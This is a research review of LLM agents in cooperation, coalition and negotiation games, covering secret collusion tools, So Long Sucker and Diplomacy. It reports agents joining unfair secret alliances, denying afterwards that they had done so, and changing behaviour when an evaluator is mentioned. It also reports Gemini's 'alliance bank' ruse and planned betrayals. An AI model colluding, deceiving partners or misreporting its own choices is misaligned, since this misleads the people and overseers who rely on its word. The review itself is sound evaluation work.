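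Claude's 57% is harder to interpret because it measures how often the model cooperated in round ten, whether or not its opponent had just cooperated. Affonso pools several games and a range of fixed opponents, including some that always defect. Over all rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after one had defected. If it cooperated at the same rates in round ten, a 57% cooperation rate would mean that about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round nine. Opus might then have repaid favours as often in the last round as it did overall. If more of its opponents had cooperated, its repayment rate may have fallen well below 92.8%.

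The sample is small too. Each of the strongest models played each game only once against each opponent, and the fewest cooperation games any model played was 56. With 56 games, a result of 57% has a 95% interval from about 44% to 69%, which is still far above both zero and the human range.

Affonso suggests that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, since its reasoning often mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. He adds that the model may not be inclined to apply backward induction to these games. Some models clearly don't apply it. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* tested Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters in a ten-round public goods game. The largest one contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more, out of 20, when the game had no fixed end. But it almost never contributed less in the final round, even when the prompt pointed out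 that the round was final. It seems to have recognized the type of game without working out that contributing in the last round could bring no later return.

The same model did respond to other players' generosity. When the experimenter told it the others' average contribution, it raised its own by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token in that average. For people who match others' contributions, the figure is 0.5 to 0.7. An agent that cared only about its own tokens would have contributed nothing. So some models have learned to match others' contributions, but doing so without taking account of the last round is not the same as deciding to give up tokens to repay them.

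Other agents understand that cooperating in the last round cannot earn them anything later. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* quotes a Mixtral agent whose partner had cooperated in the first two rounds of a three-round game, but who defected in the third because "there are no future rounds to consider for reciprocity". In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation among three agents also collapsed towards the end of ten rounds, as Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large all moved towards selfish play.

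Experiments like these are informative only if the agents know when the game will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its own first version, which had treated steady cooperation as a departure from backward induction. The agents cooperated 89–95% of the time through round 15, the last one, but the prompt had told them only the current round number, so they had no reason to expect the game to stop there.

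### Does reasoning make agents less generous?

If models repay favours out of habit, and calculation overrides that habit, then models that reason before acting should repay less. Two studies from 2025 offer some support for this. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that reasoning made models less willing to cooperate or to punish those who broke norms. Groups that included reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 also earned less. Tewolde and colleagues cite similar work by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in which reasoning models became free-riders in public goods games.

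In tests from 2026, the difference between models with and without reasoning seems to have mostly disappeared. Both versions of Gemini 3 Flash defected in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games, and when the games were repeated, they scored 63 with reasoning and 65 without. In Affonso's experiments, the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% with reasoning and 28.5% without.

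These comparisons are better controlled than comparisons between unrelated models, since they mostly change only whether the model reasons. They don't refute the earlier results, which concern older models. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models. If so, a model with reasoning switched off can still make a selfish choice because of the reasoning it was trained on.

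### A test that would separate the explanations

The last-round evidence suggests that the Gemini 3 models cooperate out of calculation, since they do so while they gain from it and then stop completely. Calculating its own points doesn't explain Claude's behaviour, but a norm of returning favours isn't the only other possible explanation.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always defected in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games, while closely related Claude models cooperated in more than half of Affonso's last rounds. Affonso's agents had played nine earlier rounds, so they may have had favours to return. The instructions also differed. Tewolde and colleagues told agents to maximize their own points, whereas the example prompt that Affonso prints gives no goal. An agent without a goal might reasonably assume that it should do well for both players. It is therefore unclear from these results whether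 the agents in Affonso's study were following a norm of repayment or responding to the prompt's wording.

In a decisive experiment, returning the favour must leave the agent worse off, and the agent must know that its move is the last and that no one will see it. Suppose A and B start with 10 points each. A can give up 1 point so that B gains 3, which leaves A with 9 and B with 13. B then makes the last move. It can keep its points or give up 1 so that A gains 3, which would leave them with 12 each. The experimenter states in the prompt that A will never learn what B chose, that no other player will see it, and that the two will not meet again.

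In half of the games, A chooses to help B. In the other half, the software makes the same transfer and B knows that A had no say in it. The points are the same in both versions, so only the favour differs. An agent that maximizes its own points keeps them in both versions. An agent that dislikes inequality gives some to A in both. An agent that repays favours does so only, or at least more often, when A chose to help.

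The experimenters should run both versions with a selfish goal and with no goal, and describe B's option once as returning a favour and once with a neutral label. If B responds differently to A's choice and the software's transfer only when the word "favour" is used, the wording explains most of the difference. If the difference remains with a neutral label and an instruction to maximize B's own points, a learned norm is by far the best explanation. Increasing the number of points B gives up to repay A from 1 to 2 and then 5 would also measure how strong the norm is.

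After B's move, the experimenters should ask it whether another round would follow and who would learn of its choice, to tell whether B was repaying the favour or had misunderstood the game. No prompt can guarantee that an agent believes it has no audience, but comparing this version with one in which A and later partners see the choice would show how much B's behaviour depends on being seen. Agents could also play again with new anonymous partners, as *SODE* (2026) has them do to track whether first defections come earlier with experience.

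The experiment would need only about 62 games in each version for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the repayment rate from 10% to 30%.

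## Do agents choose allies consistently?

If agents choose allies by calculating payoffs, rewording an offer without changing its payoffs should not change their choice. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) ran the most direct test of this in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*. They offered agents a secret advantage over other players and described it in six ways.

### A secret tool for two

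Four agents play a game, and the software offers one of them a tool to share with one other player. The tool is either a private message channel or a source of strategic hints that only the two partners see. If the agent accepts, it names a partner, who is then invited to share the tool. Either agent can refuse without penalty, and the tool works only if both accept. The other two players are never told about it.

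The agents play one of two games. In Liar's Bar, a player lays cards face down and claims, truthfully or not, that they all match a target card. Only the next player can challenge the claim. Whoever loses the challenge risks elimination, and the chance starts at one in six and rises each time. An ally in the next seat is valuable because it can let a bluff pass.

In Cleanup, players earn a point for each apple they collect. Pollution builds up in a river and eventually stops apples from growing, so someone has to spend time cleaning it. A player can also "zap" a neighbour, freezing them for five steps.

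The basic offer said that the tool would help the agent against the other players and was unfair to them. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every offer.

### Six ways to make the same offer

The table shows how often four of the models accepted under each wording. The first figure in each cell is for the channel and the second is for the hints, both in percent.

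| Wording of the offer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4.1 | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: openly unfair | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Neutral | 100, 49 | 58, 90 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| No mention of the game's designer | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 52, 100 | 100, 100 |
| No use of the word "unfair" | 0, 0 | 0, 86 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| List of ethical concerns | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
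| Ethical concerns and possible penalties | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 52 |

Both models that refused the openly unfair offer often accepted the neutral one. GPT-4.1 switched from always accepting to always refusing when the prompt listed ethical concerns. Most of these changes are hard to explain by calculation, because the tool did the same thing each time. It is particularly odd that Mixtral's acceptance rose from 0% to 52% (last row) when the threat of disqualification and lost points was added, since that should make the hints less attractive.

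A norm of fairness explains some of the refusals. When Zeng and Rudzicz offered tools that every player could use on equal terms, with a prompt that stressed their fairness, Qwen2.5-72B accepted all of them. Claude refused them all, so unfairness may not have been why it refused the secret tools, although all 40 explanations collected from it mentioned fairness or integrity. GPT-4.1 also acknowledged the unfairness in 36 of 40 explanations for accepting the secret tools.

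Under similar neutral wording, the two refusers accepted tools open to everyone at most 37% of the time, less often than they accepted secret tools, so the neutral prompt did not simply make them more agreeable.

But besides changing the tone, the neutral prompt left out the statement that the tool was unfair and the promise of much higher scores. An agent that refuses to cheat might still accept a private conversation without being inconsistent. However, the prompt still said that the other players did not know about the tool, so an agent could have worked out that they would be at a disadvantage. The results therefore show that these models often fail to recognize or act on unfairness unless the prompt points it out, but not that they respond only to the prompt's wording.

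Zeng and Rudzicz also removed the instruction to maximize survival and points but kept the rules and the openly unfair offer. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, while its acceptance of the channel stayed at 100%. DeepSeek-R1's fell to 24% for the hints and 68% for the channel. Rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the eight models with downloadable weights did not change. So some models' willingness to join an unfair alliance partly reflects an instruction to win, as do the selfish choices in one-shot games.

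### Newer models and a mention of an evaluator

Zeng and Rudzicz repeated the offers with four newer models, collecting 50 responses for each figure below.

| Model | Channel, openly unfair | Channel, neutral | Hints, openly unfair | Hints, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

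The newer GPT models refused unfair offers much more often than GPT-4.1 did, but they still stopped objecting when the wording was neutral. Claude Opus 5 always accepted the unfair channel and never accepted the unfair hints, even though both prompts described the tool as unfair.

The researchers also added a sentence saying that an outside evaluator either could or could not inspect the decision. Claude Sonnet 5 then refused both neutral tools in every case, even when the evaluator could not inspect the decision. An agent worried about being caught would have refused only when the evaluator could inspect it. Sonnet 5 seems to have reacted to the mention of an evaluator, perhaps because the mention suggested a test.

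Small changes to the prompt could matter just as much. Each prompt had five versions, with different player names and slightly different sentences about the evaluator. When the evaluator could inspect the decision, Opus 5 accepted the unfair channel 20% of the time on average. The reported spread means that it accepted every time in one version and never in the other four, so testing only one version would have given a rate of either 100% or 0%.

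Agents also gave unreliable accounts of their choices afterwards. In 72 of 456 follow-up conversations about the secret tools, an agent denied accepting one. Nearly all the denials came when the observer could see only the agent's public report and not the record of its decision. In that condition, Sonnet 5 always denied accepting the secret tools, and it also denied accepting most of the fair ones. Opus 5 never denied accepting a secret tool. Researchers need to use the log rather than the agents' answers to find out who is allied with whom.

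### Whom they invited

GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could invite one another to form alliances. For the hints, GPT-4.1 chose Claude in 97% of its offers, DeepSeek-R1 chose Claude in 95%, and Gemini chose GPT-4.1 in 99%. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers and 5% of DeepSeek-R1's led to an alliance.

The inviting agents could not learn from these refusals, because each offer was independent and GPT-4.1 never saw what Claude had done before. It did see the name of each player's model, and 17 of its 40 explanations mentioned the partner's abilities or how well they would work together. In one, it described Claude as "likely to be logical and strategic". None of the four could choose a partner from its own company, so a preference for related models cannot explain the pattern.

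Choosing a capable partner is sensible, but a calculating agent would also consider how likely that partner is to accept. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 expects to gain twice as much from an alliance with Claude as from one with GPT-4.1, which accepted every invitation. It should ask Claude only if it thinks Claude is at least 50% likely to accept. The offer was openly unfair, which gave some reason to doubt that the chance was that high.

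The choice of partner also depended on the tool. GPT-4.1 invited Claude in 70% of its channel offers and 97% of its hint offers, while the figures for DeepSeek-R1 were 77% and 95%. These choices may still be consistent, because the best partner for exchanging messages may not be the best for following shared hints.

Calculation would not have helped the agents much, because the prompts for these offers left out the seating order, and the most important fact about an ally in Liar's Bar is whether it sits next to you. The researchers shuffled the list of partners each time, which rules out a simple habit of choosing the first name. The agents could therefore choose mostly by the models' names and reputations. A strong preference based on a name fits the cue explanation, but a calculating agent might also rely on names when it knows nothing else.

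### What the alliances did in play

Zeng and Rudzicz ran full games only with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than GPT-4.1 or Claude. They ran each condition three times, with 50 games per run in Liar's Bar and 20 in Cleanup. The table gives average scores per game before and after the alliance began.

| Game and tool | Allies, before | Allies, after | Outsiders, before | Outsiders, after |
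|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar, channel | 10.33 | 31.80 | 2.99 | 3.06 |
| Liar's Bar, hints | 11.88 | 21.89 | 2.36 | 3.08 |
| Cleanup, channel | 6.79 | 5.87 | 5.54 | 0.32 |
| Cleanup, hints | 6.35 | 6.61 | 6.19 | 0.06 |

In Liar's Bar, the allies gained a lot and the outsiders' scores hardly changed. The allies challenged 30.7% of the time with the channel, down from 97.6% without it, and they promised not to challenge each other in about three quarters of their messages.

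In Cleanup, the outsiders collected almost nothing after the alliance began, but the allies were hardly better off. With the channel, the four players together collected about half as many apples as before. The outsiders had previously spent about 31% of their actions cleaning the river, compared with 3% for the allies, so freezing the outsiders probably removed most of the labour that kept the apples growing. The allies' behaviour looks more like following the idea of an alliance against the others than calculating what would earn the most.

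The prompts encouraged the agents to promise not to challenge each other. Zeng and Rudzicz write that no prompt asked for these promises, but the printed invitation lists never challenging the other agent as a condition of joining. The invitation for the channel used the same template and also asked the partner to help eliminate the other players. The hints repeated the instruction never to challenge an ally. These games show that small models can carry out a pact described to them, but they are poor evidence that the models would invent one.

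### Groupings that no agent wants to leave

In the secret-tool experiment, one agent chooses once. If agents can keep moving between groups, their preferences also determine whether the groups ever stop changing. Game theorists study this with hedonic games, in which an agent cares only about who is in its own group. A partition, which places each agent in exactly one group, is Nash-stable if no agent would rather move to another group or be alone while the others stay where they are.

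Some hedonic games have no stable partition. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, give an example with a strong agent and a weak one. Alone, the strong agent earns 0.85 and the weak one 0.25. Together they earn 0.63, which they split equally, so each gets about 0.32. The weak agent gains by joining the strong one, but the strong one then gains by leaving, so neither arrangement is stable.

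Guo and colleagues had six agents form groups to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. Two agents ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B. In each round, the agents said whether they wanted to move, and one of them could move. An episode ended when nobody wanted to move or after 30 rounds. The researchers ran 400 episodes with each of several prompting methods, including the three below.

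| Prompting method | Same preference when asked again | Stable partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 64% | 41.8% |
| General step-by-step reasoning | 74% | 58.4% |
| Five-step comparison of the two groups | 86% | 73.2% |

Putting agents into groups at random produced a stable partition 28.3% of the time. The five-step method had agents compare the members' abilities, look for gaps, estimate each group's performance, consider the effort of coordinating and then state a preference.

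Guo and colleagues argue that consistent preferences matter more for stability than accurate ones, because an agent that always prefers a slightly worse group will stay in it, while one that changes its mind will keep moving even if it is right most of the time. In one unstable episode, an agent repeatedly joined and left the same group. Small lapses also add up. If a partition depends on five close decisions, an agent that answers consistently 86% of the time has about a 47% chance (0.86⁵) of being consistent on all five. At 64%, the chance falls to about 11%.

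The experiment doesn't establish this argument, however, because methods that made the agents more consistent also made them more accurate. The two measures were almost perfectly correlated across the five conditions, so either could have produced the improvement.

The agents' choices also conflict with their payoffs. Guo and colleagues calculate a group's value from its best score in each skill, minus a penalty that rises with its size, and divide the result equally among the members. With the scores they report for their six agents, each would earn between 0.51 and 0.57 alone but at most 0.19 in a pair. Agents that maximised their payoff would therefore all work alone, but the average group had 2.1 members under the five-step method. The agents called these groups stable because they said they did not want to leave, although leaving would have roughly tripled their payoff. The prompt told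 them to look for complementary strengths, which may have led them to overvalue working together.

The models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The distinction between repeating a question and rewording it should still be useful, because an agent can give the same answer every time to one version of a question and the opposite answer every time to another. When Zeng and Rudzicz offered the openly unfair tools to their four smallest models, the models accepted in all 4,000 responses. Those agents were perfectly consistent by Guo and colleagues' measure, but one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, refused every time when the prompt listed ethical concerns.

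### Proposals that need votes

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), three agents each try to get the best payoff for the group they represent, but they need one another's votes to pass a plan. One agent requests a plan, and another chooses the only plan that all three then vote on. If the plan fails, each group gets a fallback payoff.

In games with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 proposals passed under majority rule, and all 15 benefited some groups at the expense of another. When every representative had to agree, only two proposals passed, and both left everyone better off. The majority-rule results fit the theory of minimal winning coalitions, since two votes were enough to pass a proposal.

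A second experiment, with Qwen3-Next-80B, required all three votes. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have picked one of them half the time. The model chose one of these plans in only six of 60 games. When the prompt showed how many groups would gain from each plan, it chose one in 31 of 60. Both versions had the same payoffs and stated that the proposer needed three yes votes.

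The voters behaved much more like calculating agents than the proposers did. They approved all 37 proposals that benefited everyone. In the other 83 cases, the representative whose group would lose voted no. The same model could therefore recognize a bad deal for its own group, but as proposer it often failed to anticipate that another representative would reject a deal that was bad for theirs.

The extra count may have prompted the proposer to be fair, or it may have saved it a step of calculation. It added no new information, since the model could have counted the gains itself. Ali could separate the two explanations by showing an equally prominent number unrelated to who gains. If that number had no effect, the count was probably helping the model to calculate.

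In longer negotiations, a model's agreeableness may also influence its choice of allies. *Digital Pantheon* (2026), a simulation of coalition talks between political parties, describes models trained on human feedback as too neutral and agreeable for sustained partisanship. Its designers trained the agents further to keep them loyal to their parties' positions. A model without this training might therefore join a coalition even on poor terms, because it gives way easily.

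### Stories, numbers and silence

Wording also has large effects outside alliances. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models two-player games set in dangerous situations, such as rival states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. In the stories based on the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperated 47% of the time. When the researchers removed the story and showed only the payoffs, the models chose the selfish equilibrium move about 91% of the time.

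The stories mentioned accidents, public fear and moral costs, which a model may reasonably care about even if the payoff table leaves them out. A better comparison keeps the story and adds the numbers. In the prisoner's dilemma and the similar game of chicken, adding them made models choose what was best for the group less often, by 10.6 percentage points on average. The numbers probably drew attention to the players' own payoffs, though they may also have made the game easier to understand.

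Models also responded very differently to the same stories, which cues alone can't explain. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%.

A test's format can also determine which behaviours it finds. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues have agents state a private intention, announce a move publicly and then act. This makes broken promises easy to detect, but it also requires every agent to make an announcement, even one that would otherwise have stayed silent.

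Shi, Zhang and colleagues removed this requirement in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*. Their GPT-5.4 agents gathered resources, talked freely and had goals described in a story. No prompt mentioned strategy or deception. Agents with shared goals deceived others in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for competitive agents.

But the competitive agents also said less and hoarded resources. Rounds in which they planned to deceive outnumbered rounds of impulsive deception by about four to one, and the ratio was roughly reversed for agents with shared goals. Across the groups, between 61% and 93% of the rounds with planned deception contained no deceptive message, because the agents carried out their plans by withholding information.

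Tests of alliances can miss quiet behaviour in the same way. An agent that accepts one of Zeng and Rudzicz's tools has to name a partner, so the test cannot record that an agent wants the hints but not an ally. An agent could also help another player without announcing an alliance, and a researcher who counts only invitations and promises would conclude that the two were not allied.

### How strong is the case for cues?

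There is strong evidence that wording affects whether agents join an alliance. The effect appears in old and new models, and a change in wording can move a model from never accepting to always accepting. The evidence is much weaker that wording affects which partners agents choose, because the clearest preferences come from a test in which agents knew little about the partners except their names. The voting results also suggest that some apparent responses to cues are calculation errors that a clearer presentation can correct.

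A fair test would give the agent the same facts under every wording. Suppose agent A can earn 6 points by allying with B, 4 by allying with C and 3 by staying alone. Every prompt would state these numbers, the points the outsider would lose, and the chance each partner will accept. One version would call the arrangement a "secret alliance" and another a "private channel". The experimenter would also shuffle the order of the partners and switch their model names.

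The next step would be to swap the payoffs, so that C is worth 6 points and B is worth 4. An agent that chooses by payoff would switch to C under both wordings, while one that responds to names would stay with the same model wherever its name appeared. In some games, B would also have helped A earlier, which would show how many points A would give up to return the favour.

Finally, a test could raise the outsider's loss from 0 to 2 to 10 points while keeping the wording the same. An agent with a norm of fairness should become less willing to join as the loss grows, even if the word "unfair" never appears. If its answer changes only when that word appears, it is responding to the label rather than to the size of the loss.

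## Do agents keep agreements when only one can win?

In a game that only one player can win, an agent that stays loyal to its partner for too long lets that partner win. Agents face this problem in O'Neill and colleagues' territory game, the bargaining game So Long Sucker, and Diplomacy. Deals between players are not binding in any of the three.

### People and agents as partners

The territory game's map has four corner regions, and each player secretly needs two that are diagonally opposite. There are only two such pairs, so any two players need either the same regions or different ones, with no partial overlap. With four players, at least two must need the same pair. Players with different objectives can help each other for a while, but each has to stop helping before the other finishes.

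In one game, Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, allied with both Blue and Green, and then talked Blue into attacking Green. When Blue later turned on Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive it and renewed the alliance. Yellow then used Blue's support, betrayed Blue on turn 17 and won.

To compare agents with people, the researchers had 40 students and faculty members play 82 games, each against three agents. They then ran games from the same starting positions with only agents playing. The average agent in the table is the mean of six models from the Gemini, Grok and GPT families. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest estimated strength of the six.

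| | People | Average agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% or 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops made, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of troops received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
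| Negotiations with deception | not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

The paper gives two figures for how often people closed a deal, 83.5% in the text of the results and 73.5% in the introduction and appendix. Both are well below the agents' rates, so people failed to reach a deal more often than the agents did.

O'Neill and colleagues found that people were significantly less reliable partners than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 77.7% of its agreements (p = 0.0006). They describe people as significantly less reliable than agents in general, but the gap between people and the average agent could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). Gemini's games were also shorter, at about five rounds compared with seven for people, so its agreements had less time to break down. People had only agents as partners, and they might treat promises to other people differently.

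The reliability measure counts every agreement equally, however hard it was to keep. A promise not to attack someone on the far side of the map is easy to keep, and a player who makes many such promises will look dependable. We therefore can't tell from a rate of 70% how often agents kept their word when breaking it would have helped them win.

Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived its opponents more often than the average agent did, yet it kept more of its agreements. An agent can do both by honouring a promise not to attack while hiding that it needs the same regions as its partner. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to judge deception, with instructions to count hiding important intentions in bad faith, which is hard to separate from ordinary secrecy in a game with secret objectives. The human players left no written reasoning, so the study cannot compare their honesty with the agents'.

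People received more than five promises of troops for each one they made, while the average agent promised more than it received and Gemini promised almost twice as much. Gemini still won about as often as people did, so its generosity didn't prevent it from winning.

The average agent also mostly attacked opponents it had not been negotiating with. People and Gemini, who won about twice as often, were more willing to attack an opponent they had been talking to. An agent can do this without breaking its word if a deal lasts only a turn or two.

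### What happens when the instructions change

The researchers next changed the instructions or options of one agent at a time and had that agent play against unmodified agents from 162 starting positions.

| Change | Games won | Agreements kept | Negotiations with deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 70.6% | 21.1% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% | – | – |
| One partner throughout | 16.7% | 77.0% | 7.4% |
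| Harder bargaining | 30.9% | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Seeking troops from others | 30.9% | 69.6% | 22.9% |
| Deception | 32.7% | 62.2% | 83.0% |

An agent that could not negotiate won about half as often. Its three opponents could still talk to one another, so this result measures the disadvantage of being left out rather than the value of negotiation in general.

An agent told to use deception when necessary deceived others in four times as many negotiations, but the share of agreements it kept fell by only about eight percentage points, so most of its deception must have involved something other than breaking promises. Its success depended on opponents that accepted nearly every deal. Because each game has only one winner, four agents could not all win more often by lying more.

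Of the five agents, the one with a single partner comes closest to a test of loyalty. It was instructed to return to the same partner every turn, "regardless of circumstances". It kept more agreements, lied less and won less, although the drop in wins could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Even if the drop is real, it may come from giving up other potential partners rather than from staying loyal to this one.

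All of these results need repeating. The researchers compared five changes with the same baseline, so a strict correction requires a p-value below 0.01. The smallest was 0.013, for the agent that could not negotiate.

The prompt calls the action that opens a conversation "collude" and suggests using it to form alliances. This wording may also partly explain why an agent closes 94% of its negotiations with a deal.

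### So Long Sucker

The game theorists Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik invented So Long Sucker in 1950. De Carufel and Jerade (2024) set out its rules formally in *So Long Sucker*. In Nash's version, each of four players starts with seven chips of their own colour. On a turn, a player places a chip on a new or existing pile, then chooses the next player from those whose colour is not in that pile. If all four colours are there, the turn goes to the player whose topmost chip is furthest down the pile.

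When a chip lands on another of the same colour, the player who owns that colour captures the pile. That player discards at least one chip from the pile, keeps the rest and moves next. Players may play, discard or give away any chips they hold of other colours. A player who has no chips when it is their turn to move is out unless someone donates one, and the last player left wins.

A position adapted from De Carufel and Jerade shows why players need help. It is Yellow's turn, and Yellow has only a blue chip left. Red has one red chip and wants to capture a pile that contains, from the bottom up, a blue, a yellow and a red chip. If Yellow covers the red chip or gives the turn to Green, Red may lose its chance. Red therefore proposes that Yellow start a new pile with the blue chip and let Red move next. In return, Red will capture the other pile and give Yellow the yellow chip from it.

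Yellow agrees. Red plays its chip, takes the pile, discards the blue chip and holds two red chips and a yellow one. If Red keeps its promise, Yellow has a chip and stays in the game. But Red moves next. It could keep the yellow chip, start a new pile with a red one and give the turn to Yellow, who has nothing to play. Unless Blue or Green donates a chip, Yellow is out and the turn returns to Red.

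Red may still do better to keep its promise. Players must make their deals in public, so Blue and Green would see the betrayal, and Red will probably need someone to pass it the turn again. This reason weakens as players drop out. When two are left, a gift only keeps the last opponent alive, and De Carufel and Jerade leave gifts out of their analysis of that endgame.

The rules of So Long Sucker are hard for programs to learn even without the bargaining. *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'* (Sharan and Adak, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train agents on a version with no negotiation. Over 10,000 training games, the agents reached about half of the maximum reward but still made some illegal moves. They were rewarded for legal moves and short games, so the score is only weak evidence of whether they learned to help one another.

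### The "alliance bank"

*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* describes 162 games of So Long Sucker from January 2026, played by Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. The agents could send messages and use a tool to write private thoughts.

Which model won depended heavily on the length of the game. With three chips per player, games lasted about 17 turns, and GPT-OSS won 67% of them while Gemini won 9%. With seven chips, games lasted about 54 turns, and Gemini won 90% while GPT-OSS won 10%, leaving none for Kimi K2 or Qwen3.

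The article attributes Gemini's success to manipulation that builds up over time. Gemini offered to hold other players' chips "for safekeeping", called the arrangement an "alliance bank" and promised to return the chips once the board was clear. Shortly before winning one game, it announced that the bank was closed. The article also counts 107 cases in which an agent's private thoughts contradicted its messages. In one of them, Gemini planned to ally with Blue, eliminate Yellow and then betray Blue, but told Yellow that the two of them could win together, which the rules make impossible.

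In another 16 games, four copies of Gemini played one another. They never mentioned a bank. They used the word "rotation", for an arrangement in which everyone took turns, 377 times, compared with 12 times in the games against other models. The article concludes that Gemini cooperates with its equals and exploits weaker opponents.

Some of the evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. The article notes that each copy won about 25% of the time, but four copies of one model will always average 25%, however they treat one another. Gemini never mentioned the bank in the 16 games between copies, but it mentioned it only 23 times in the other 146 games. At that rate, 16 games would produce only two or three mentions, so finding none is not very surprising, although four copies had more chances to bring it up.

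The difference in talk about rotation is large enough to take seriously, but rotation is not necessarily fair. Suppose four players with seven chips each take strict turns starting new piles. After 28 turns nobody has any chips, so the first player cannot move and is out. Under the usual rules, the turn then goes back to the fourth player and then to the third, who are also out. The second player wins without having captured anything. A calculating agent who plays second should therefore welcome the rotation, while the others should break it before the chips run out. The article does not report how the rotations ended.

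Weak opponents complicate the comparison between short and long games. Two of Gemini's three opponents never won a seven-chip game, and a model that kept better track of the board would also have a growing advantage over 54 turns. Running the same match-ups without messages would show how much of Gemini's lead came from talking.

Agents also lose track of what has happened. People who played the online version, which uses lighter models, found agents describing captures that had never taken place, and some found that illegal moves confused the software. The article counts "You're hallucinating", which Gemini wrote 36 times, as an attempt to make opponents doubt accurate observations. But in the example it prints, Gemini complains that Yellow keeps mentioning captures "that didn't happen", and if they didn't, the complaint was accurate.

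The write-up is informal and omits details that would help settle these questions, such as the number of games of each length and the rules for classifying a phrase as manipulative. Its claim that GPT-OSS had no private reasoning is based on the model's failure to use the private tool, but GPT-OSS is a reasoning model and could have planned its moves without the tool. The games show that an agent can invent a respectable-sounding arrangement and use it to keep its partners' chips. It is much less certain how often agents do this and whether it wins games.

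### Promises in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, which is set in Europe before the First World War, seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and a player needs 18 to win. They negotiate, then reveal their orders at the same time. One player's unit can support another's attack, so a player often learns that an ally has broken a promise of support only when the attack fails.

Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in Diplomacy in 2022 by combining a fairly small language model with a separate planning program. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which includes professional players' experiences against Diplomacy programs, reports that Cicero learned to exploit the negotiation phase. However, Wongkamjan and colleagues attributed Cicero's success mainly to better strategy rather than better communication.

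Cicero needed extensive training on human games, but Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets ordinary language models play Diplomacy without special training. They tracked the promises of four models, each of which played France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises in France's messages, and another checked them against the next set of orders. The table shows the percentage of promises each model broke.

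| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral Small | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay neutral | 10.4 | 25.3 | 23.2 | 29.9 |
| Not attack each other | 18.9 | 34.1 | 28.7 | 49.3 |
| Attack together | 59.8 | 62.3 | 78.1 | 61.6 |
| Support a unit | 65.8 | 74.4 | 76.0 | 71.8 |

Overall, Gemini broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%. The kinds of promises they made explain only a little of the difference. Almost half of Kimi's were about joint attacks, which every model often failed to carry out, but if Kimi had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48%.

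All four models broke promises to act much more often than promises to hold back. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand which promises would limit their freedom most. A simpler explanation is that a model can stay neutral by doing nothing, but to support an ally it must give a correct order to the right unit. The game rejected 6–14% of orders in the main tests, and the researchers had to work on invalid support orders, among other problems. Their method counts a failure to act as a broken promise, so some of these betrayals were probably mistakes.

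The accuracy of the judge, GPT-4o, is also uncertain. The researchers checked it by comparing its answers at different settings, and these agreed 84% of the time. Agreement with human readers would be more convincing.

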